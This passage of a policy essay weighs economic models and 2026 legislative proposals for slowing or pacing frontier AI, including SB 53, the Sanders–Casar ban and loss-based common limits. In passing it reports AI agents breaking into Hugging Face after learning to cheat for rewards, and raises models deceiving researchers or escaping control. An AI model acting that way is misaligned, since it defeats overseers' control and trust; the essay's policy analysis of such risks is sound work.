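so moving through the same dangerous levels twice as fast halves it. Suppose a society must pass through a stage with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. If it takes 100 years, the chance of disaster is about 9.5 percent, and if it takes 50 years, about 4.9 percent. If the society stops there for good, disaster is certain eventually, and more likely than not within 700 years.

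This helps only if safer times lie ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think they may, because people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Extra wealth justifies so little risk in Jones's model for the same reason. The danger might then rise and later fall as a country develops, as some kinds of pollution have. According to *Summary*, an account of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied the danger to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. He also doubted that more work on safety would be enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model, in which technology raises the danger directly, withstands his criticism.

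Their result applies when all technologies speed up together. They also give a counterexample in which tools and policies that promote safety improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. There, the acceleration cuts the chance of long-term survival to zero, even though survival was possible at the slower pace. Speeding up AI while laws and safety research advance at their usual pace looks more like this case than like a general acceleration.

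Transition risk also complicates the argument. If each new invention carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, inventing it sooner changes only when the danger comes. But if doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the yearly transition risk, perhaps because nobody has time to test anything, then speeding up increases the total transition risk. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that the safest growth rate may then be limited but is still positive as long as there is any state risk. The paper's summary adds that this rate "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against slowing AI, since someone who wants AI to advance at half its present speed also wants a positive rate of growth.

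The strength of the argument for AI depends on how large the other dangers are. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk from AI by about 1 percent and add only 0.0001 percent of risk from natural disasters. It uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent per year. Even Ord's much higher figure for engineered pandemics, one in 30 per century, comes to about 0.03 percent per year.

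The 1 percent figure for AI is a guess about how quickly safety research will improve, but even a figure thirty times smaller would roughly match the danger from pandemics. The risk of other catastrophes is therefore a good reason to hurry only if delay makes AI barely any safer or if Ord's estimates are far too low. Those estimates could become too low if existing AI models make biological weapons easier to produce, and a pause on better models would then prolong that danger.

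### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who study learning also disagree about speed, because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a possible disaster over time. If bad news arrives after many industries have adopted the technology, some of the damage is irreversible. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as long as no bad news arrives. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it may even be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

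Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology, so waiting teaches them nothing and faster adoption usually reveals problems sooner. His argument is stronger when people can withdraw the technology afterwards. It fits harms like chatbot flattery, which a company can correct, better than loss of control, where people can't use what they learn because the disaster has left them powerless.

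In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company can scale up in each period. The regulator raises the cap quickly when the evidence is reassuring and slowly, or not at all, when it is worrying.

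They prove that this speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns and however strongly it leans toward risk. A company that stays below the limit must either have bad news or want to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits in both cases, so the regulator need not worry about it. The limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and calculate the right path for it, and that no competitor escapes the rule. Those conditions are demanding for AI, but a speed limit should still appeal to people who want to build first, since it lets a company continue without winning an argument over whether the technology is safe.

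### How much safety a delay buys

All of these comparisons depend on how much safety a year of research produces, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this matters, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the chance of permanently losing control along the way is 75 percent.

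A regulator in this scenario promises to keep the danger at or below roughly 1 percent a month and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. The limit on delay is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. To keep the first promise, safety research must cut the danger from the final model to about one fifty-seventh of its original level, which means halving it almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

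When research is productive enough, a company can pause development of its models for several months to work only on safety. Its computing power meanwhile keeps growing roughly fourfold a year. A company that starts a year late can therefore follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan can guarantee that this plan keeps both promises, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

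That is far better than the break-even rule requires. But the result assumes a very high estimate of the danger, and both that estimate and the assumed productivity of research come from one group's judgments. The model also treats growing computing power as helpful, while Bostrom lists it among the dangers of a pause. If chips pile up while training stops, companies might advance suddenly when it resumes. Both could be right, depending on whether any rule still governs how companies use the extra chips.

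*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an alternative to delay, which is to take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from the research that makes models more capable. In the same scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Supporters of a pause should therefore compare it with doing more safety research at the present speed, as well as with doing nothing.

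Slowing down can also make things worse. If most of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, and safety research is making no progress, each month of delay adds a month of exposure to that danger.

### A less careful rival

A delay that makes one company's system safer may still increase the total risk if a rival launches first. Suppose the leading developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it launches now and a 5 percent chance if it waits a year, while a rival's system would have a 20 percent chance. If *q* is the chance that the rival launches during that year, the total risk from waiting is 5 percent plus 15 percent times *q*. Waiting is safer only if *q* is below one third.

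The argument from rivals therefore works only if the rival is both close behind and more dangerous than the leader is today. If the rival's system also had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, waiting could not increase the danger, however likely the rival was to win. The chance of a catastrophe should include the chance that the winner sets up a permanent dictatorship, which many people fear from a rival. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor. On that estimate, a pause of a few months is much safer than one of several years.

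Every developer can make this argument about the others, and they can't all be the most careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while each bears only part of the danger it creates. They move at full speed and complete the transition in the earlier scenario in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. When only one company slows down, the others slow down only partway, and most of the benefit is lost.

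Gan set the strength of competition in the model to produce the assumed 18-month race, so the 69 months are not a forecast. The method also fails if the race would take less than about 13 months. But the model shows how companies could all prefer a slower pace and still refuse to slow down alone. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce the danger, but the accord would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from being first.

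An agreement among American companies would not bind a foreign one. Bostrom sees some advantage in the leading developer pausing alone for as long as its lead lasts. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is very unlikely to become permanent. But a leader that is only months ahead can't gain much time this way. Government moratoriums and treaties could last longer, but they carry other dangers. An exemption for national security might move the work into military laboratories, a treaty might drive it into secret programs, and the system for enforcing a worldwide ban might remain after it is no longer needed.

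### One risk, several answers

An example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, that safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch would end most disease and remove the other threats to civilization.

| Whose lives count, and what threatens them meanwhile | Best delay |
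|---|---|
| People alive today, with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year | 8 months |
| People alive today, with the actual death rate | About 10 years |
| All future generations, with a 0.03% yearly risk from other catastrophes | About 40 years |

If safety research made no progress, the best delay would be zero in every row. More people would die during the wait, or other risks would grow, without the launch becoming any safer. Someone who counts all future generations could reject this conclusion only if they thought humanity could overcome its other dangers without superintelligence, in which case never launching might be best.

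Whether someone cares more about the far future or about people alive today therefore does not determine whether they should favor caution or speed. A person who counts only people alive today but expects safety to improve by half each year should still wait several years. There is little evidence on how quickly safety improves. OpenAI's better monitoring after the July incident suggests that some safety work produces results within weeks, but it does not show whether several years of work would be enough to control a system that could deceive the people studying it.

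### What the models leave out

In most of the models, a single planner decides when AI arrives and can end a delay on the day it stops being useful. Real pauses depend on officials who may find reasons to extend them. Bostrom describes how this could happen even if everyone acted rationally. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so it will suit them to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group of healthy leaders may have taken over and may make the same choice.

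The models also tend to include only two outcomes, success or extinction. They mostly omit a launch that leaves people alive but powerless, or a weaker system that causes a terrible but survivable accident. And the benefits arrive too quickly in these models. New medicines need clinical trials and hospitals need years to adopt them, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, so a year's delay in AI might delay most cures by less than a year. A pause gives up only the benefits that depend on the systems it prevents, and some cures don't need superintelligence. If existing AI systems can help researchers find a drug, a pause on more capable ones would not stop that drug from saving lives.

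None of the models includes consent. A heart patient can decide for herself whether to risk a dangerous operation, but a company that launches superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom would rather keep the forty years they expect than gamble them on a thousand more. A government that forbids the launch would also be deciding for everyone, including dying people who would gladly take the risk.

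## Whether an exception for AI can be kept narrow

A government that decides to restrain frontier AI has to write a law, and laws often reach further than their supporters intended, as the American policy on mirror life did. Someone can therefore accept the argument for an exception and still oppose acting on it. They may fear that caution about AI will spread to reactors and housing, or that rules for the most capable models will soon cover software that schedules dental appointments.

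### One dial for all progress

In June 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom he respects, had answered warnings about AI with arguments he considered plainly bad. He guessed that they think public debate has room for only one question, whether to have more progress or less. He compared this to a single dial that brings more homes, power and science when turned up, and more permits and vetoes for all of them when turned down.

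On this account, the best policy would be to build faster nearly everywhere and make a careful exception for whatever could end humanity. But the public can't absorb a position that complicated, so campaigning for the exception only reduces support for building in general. This hurts housing and energy. It also hurts AI, because the new rules protect established companies and restrict everyday uses without addressing the real danger. Someone who believes this and wants progress should praise AI loudly, whatever they privately think of the risk.

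Mowshowitz took his main example from the pandemic. In March 2020 Robin Hanson had suggested letting small groups choose to catch the coronavirus under controlled conditions and then isolate themselves. Cowen linked Hanson to the loose lockdown in the Netherlands, where infection was spreading more widely. Hanson protested that he had argued only for infection combined with isolation. Cowen answered that governments can send only very blunt messages, so allowing controlled infection would in practice mean letting the virus spread unchecked.

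Mowshowitz agrees that a single dial describes a good deal of politics. He says that if he controlled it, he would turn it up about as far as it goes despite the danger from AI, because a richer and more hopeful society would also make better decisions about AI. But he doubts that the dial explains everything. Covid advice did come to draw finer distinctions, for example about surfaces, singing, and meeting indoors or outdoors, because some people kept insisting on them. If everyone who understands a distinction keeps quiet because the public supposedly can't follow it, the theory becomes self-fulfilling.

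One of his readers pointed out that people had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology in general. The same reader added that a species unable to hold back dangerous technologies individually should probably slow all technology, since it would otherwise eventually destroy itself. Another reader observed that each country sets its own pace, and that China was building renewable energy while American projects waited for years.

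California has since provided a better counterexample. In 2025 the state exempted many urban apartment buildings from environmental review, allowed taller ones near train stations, and passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Scott Wiener wrote both the law on buildings near stations and SB 53. In Washington, calls to ban superintelligence grew loud in the autumn of 2026, while Congress was finishing its bill to shorten environmental reviews. The evidence that governments set a single level of caution for the whole economy is therefore weak. Keeping an exception narrow within AI is harder, because it depends on how legislators define what they want to restrict.

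### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also have one of a few causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

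Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. Nobody needs permission to train or release a model. The law places no duties on a hospital that uses a chatbot or a startup that builds a product on another company's model.

This law is about as narrow as a law on frontier AI could be, and it may be too narrow. Most of its categories of reportable incident require a death or an injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack would be reportable only if a model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI's lawyers could dispute. The law is meant to collect warnings, but it might not have covered this attack, the clearest one so far.

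A fixed computing threshold also becomes a worse measure over time. Researchers have estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability in language models by roughly two thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and the law would no longer cover a model that had it. As chips get cheaper, more companies would also train models above the threshold for ordinary purposes.

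In comments to the expert group that advised California on frontier models, the legal research institute LawAI recommended using computing power as a first filter, adding tests of what a model can do, and naming a capable body to keep the definitions up to date. SB 53 includes a weak version of the updating process. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

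### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most areas or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

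Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore apply even to new models no larger than GPT-4, which is more than three years old. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But many of the models that researchers now use to look for such breakthroughs are probably above the bill's threshold, and the pause would delay their successors.

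The sponsors had already narrowed the bill once. An early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the early wording, the permanent ban might have covered a product already on sale. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the definition in the introduced bill as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

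The bill may still cover today's models because of how it treats warning signs. Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason in November that it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. The ban extends to anyone who possesses or funds such a system, and people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

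Schlangen's reading is convincing, but the sponsors have a good reason to act on warning signs. If superintelligence could disempower everyone, a ban that applied only after someone had built it would come too late. However, the phrase "could lead to" makes the proves-too-much objection a practical problem for the courts, because a better memory could also lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's list of traits includes deceiving humans, which a poker program does when it bluffs.

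Some people who favor strict regulation still think the Sanders-Casar bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he is open to a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban that only another act of Congress could lift. He prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It would let developers freely build narrow tools, as well as systems that are well below the frontier in programming, hacking and acting on their own. Before building systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, developers would have to show an independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control those systems.

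Like the call to prohibit mirror life, Aguirre's wording puts the burden of proof on the builders of only one class of things. The word "combined" narrows that class considerably. A chess program is far better than any human at chess but can do nothing else, so the controls would not apply to it.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. Such a bill would be closer than the existing one to addressing what supporters of the exception argument fear. But the existing bill uses the term only once, without defining it. Self-improvement is also a matter of degree and has already begun, so a ban would have to specify how much to prohibit. Schlangen cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using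 AI in its research.

### Blocking the buildings

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of AI data centers nationwide. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the bill responds to a global danger by restricting local construction. Its findings quote a 2023 open letter that asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and a later call to prohibit superintelligence, and the next section prohibits new data centers.

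The sponsors give several justifications for the moratorium. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. In WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction*, Ocasio-Cortez mentions government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills before "existential harm". The halt would last until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Legislators could disagree indefinitely about whether a law meets that condition.

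The exception argument gives some support to a national moratorium on data center construction. Data centers are large and hard to hide, so inspectors could check a construction ban more easily than a limit on training runs, which can be done in secret. A construction ban would also leave fewer unused chips ready for use when it ended, and a buildup of such chips is one of Bostrom's worries about a pause on training.

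But data centers also run the ordinary services that the argument is supposed to leave alone, and a shortage would probably hurt those first. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. If it can't build more data centers, it can still double the chips it uses for research by cutting off every customer, and a company racing toward superintelligence might cut off some of them. It could also build abroad. A government worried about dangerous training would do better to limit the training than to limit construction.

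The exception argument supports local moratoria even less. A county that turns down a data center sends it to another county, and the world's risk stays about the same. A county can also trade its veto to the developer for a new school or lower taxes, which could be a fair deal for residents but would do nothing to keep a superintelligent machine under control. People who live beside the site know the most about its noise and fumes, but they have no special knowledge of the models inside. If the danger is global, the county board also represents almost none of the people at risk.

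Residents may still have good reasons to object, as they did in Memphis. But an abundance supporter who fears AI can respond with fixed limits on pollution and still oppose local vetoes without contradiction, even when a veto would slow an AI company down. The temptation to make an exception is strong, though, and Walker reports that the fight against data centers has already united Sanders with the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. If people who fear extinction join such campaigns for their popularity, the builders' suspicion that every fear of AI ends in another veto will look more reasonable.

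### Preparing to regulate

The legal scholars Winter and Bullock suggest in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They think companies will neglect dangers to national security and democracy because most of the harm would fall on others. They also reject strict precaution, partly because officials can't decide what to restrict using a principle that starts from ignorance about the dangers. They want governments, mostly at taxpayers' expense, to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, learn to test models before release, and set voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft.

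Training officials before they are needed applies the idea of option value to institutions. Dean Ball fears that early rules will remove choices people may later want, and Winter and Bullock fear that a lack of trained officials will do the same. Suppose an agency takes two years to become competent, and a clear warning arrives one year before a catastrophe. If the government starts hiring only when the warning comes, the agency won't be competent until a year after the catastrophe. If it started early enough, it can use the year to respond, and if no warning ever comes, it has lost only the money spent on salaries.

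Many opponents of stricter rules could accept this, as Ball's support for transparency suggests. But parts of the essay go further than its conclusion. Winter and Bullock argue that, given the stakes, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth the cost. That reasoning would justify an enormous agency as easily as a small one. They also say mandatory testing would hardly burden companies, which is true only if developers get the results quickly.

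Their proposal for flexible definitions would let officials redefine "frontier model" without new legislation. Officials could then keep up with technical change, but they could also extend the exception without a vote. A legislature could reduce that danger by fixing the definition's purpose in law and letting officials choose the measure. For example, the law could say that the definition may cover only models close to the most capable of the day. For a similar reason, LawAI recommends including clauses that state a law's purpose.

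The essay doesn't explain when a government should use its new powers. Having those powers is valuable only if officials eventually recognize when to use them, and even after years of preparation they would still need a trigger.

### From a pause to a pace

The "pacing" proposals of 2026 are attempts at a narrow exception. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz later defended, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AI above a given level of ability. They think the United States could start alone, partly because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would then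 be less advanced.

A pause stops development and later restarts it, whereas pacing would adjust its speed to how well people were coping. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds pacing more promising but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. He expects politicians to turn to a flawed version unless someone works out the details soon.

A definition of the AI work to be restricted tends to grow because a broader one is harder to evade. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit how much computing AI companies use to make models more capable. The definition that is hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does. They propose to leave out several kinds of work, including some safety research and some product development, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake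 than let a company disguise its capabilities work.

That is a sensible protection against cheating, but it is also how a narrow exception becomes a broad one. The damage would be limited here because each company would have a computing allowance. If officials wrongly counted a harmless project against the allowance, the company could still carry it out and would have somewhat less computing left for other work, whereas the same mistake under a ban would end the project.

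### The dispute over measuring capability

In a November 2026 article, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set the pace by adopting "common limits" on their models, based on a measure called loss and on other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the article the most important thing the company had published in a while.

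Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at step *i*, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's prediction of the next token is about as uncertain as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

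A limit triggered by a model's loss could take effect while developers can still easily stop, because they know the loss before the later training that teaches the model to write code and carry out tasks. The July attack shows why an early limit matters, since it happened before any release. A limit on loss also keeps working when companies find ways to train equally good models with less computing, unlike the computing thresholds in SB 53 and the Sanders–Casar bill.

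Comparing companies is harder, partly because their models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ is 500 for both. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that divides it into 200 has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, since both models then score 0.5. But the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of them had used in training, and OpenAI admits that it set aside only a small amount of text for its own measurements.

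A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure the effects of the later training. Mowshowitz notes that, on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Between the two releases, OpenAI had taught its models to reason at length before answering, and nearly all the progress came from such changes. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed all of those changes.

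Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and praised loss as a research tool, but wrote that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would need to offset. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A limit on loss alone would therefore leave companies free to do more reinforcement learning. This could make the danger worse, because models can learn during that stage to pursue high scores by any available means, including the kind of cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack.

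Kaplan thinks the aim should be to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures closer to that aim: how much of a company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk staff.

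These measures track the feared event more closely than loss does, but outsiders can't easily check them, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up its research, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. Public inspectors with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence without passing it on, as tax officials see company accounts.

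The companies' disagreement matters less than it seems, because a rule could use loss as an early warning and measures of automated research to decide what happens next. Each would catch some of what the other missed. But neither company has an obvious reason to prefer a measure that makes its own models look dangerous, which is a good argument for letting someone else choose the measures.

### What the argument requires of a rule

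The argument for an exception is about losses that people can't repair, so a narrow rule should apply when a developer is about to take a step it can't reverse. Publishing a model's weights is one such step. Letting agents reach outside systems, or letting AI conduct AI research without supervision, may be another. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough proxy for irreversibility, since a company can still delete a model it has trained.

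Waiting is useful only if people learn something or make the technology safer in the meantime. A rule that delays development should therefore fund research or require tests, and name the questions researchers are trying to answer. Customers, courts and ordinary regulators can correct most of the harm AI does, so build-first reasoning should still apply to everyday uses.

A rule justified by option value also needs a believable end. In the earlier worked example, a halt was worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent was below about 22 percent. Vetoes make a believable end hard to arrange. If renewing a rule took ten approvals, each with an independent 90 percent chance, a rule with an expiry date would be renewed only about 35 percent of the time, even if almost everyone thought it was still necessary. Repealing a permanent rule through the same ten approvals would also succeed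 only about 35 percent of the time, even if almost everyone thought the rule was useless. The choice between an expiry date and a permanent rule therefore determines whether vetoes favor building or restriction.

Whether a restriction should expire depends on which mistake would be worse. It seems right for a pause on models like today's to expire, because people lose a great deal if it continues for no reason. But the size of the possible loss could justify a ban on superintelligence even if nobody expected to learn anything, and an accidental lapse could be fatal. Aguirre's wording suits such a ban because it has no end date but lets developers build superintelligence once they can show they can control it.

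Congress could also guarantee regular decisions on whether to keep a limit on AI. To close military bases after the Cold War, it had an independent commission draw up a list that took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list by a deadline. A similar commission could recommend every two years whether to tighten, loosen or end the AI limit. The recombinant DNA rules were loosened without such a commission, but biologists could test the dangers of their work more easily than AI companies can.

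| Proposal | Applies at an irreversible step? | Requires learning? | Has a believable end? | Leaves ordinary uses alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, it depends on computing and revenue | Yes | No, but officials review its definitions yearly | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Partly | Some, through plans that companies must file | Not for the ban, and no date for the pause | Probably not |
| Data-center moratorium | No | No | No | No |
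| Radical Optionality | It has no trigger | Yes | It restricts little that would need to end | Mostly |
| Common limits on loss | Partly, since they apply before a model can act | Yes | Yes, if the milestones are clear | Yes |
| Aguirre's wording | Partly | Only by developers who want to proceed | Yes, for a developer who can show control | Yes |

SB 53 has no expiry date, but it needs one less than the other proposals do, because a reporting duty doesn't stop anyone from building. The common limits have more of the required features than any other restrictive proposal, but they are voluntary. A company would decide for itself whether it had reached a milestone, and could drop the promise if a rival pulled ahead. How strict the limits are also depends on how the milestones are defined. The limit would amount to a ban if "understanding" a model meant explaining everything it does, but would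 change nothing if "understanding" meant passing a few of the company's own tests.

A law could make such limits binding and let outside inspectors judge the milestones. Casar's pared-down bill could do this if he replaced its flat ban with a rule that let developers automate more of their research as they showed they could supervise it. He would still have to define self-improvement so that it covers thousands of AI agents designing their successor overnight but not a programmer asking a chatbot to fix a bug.
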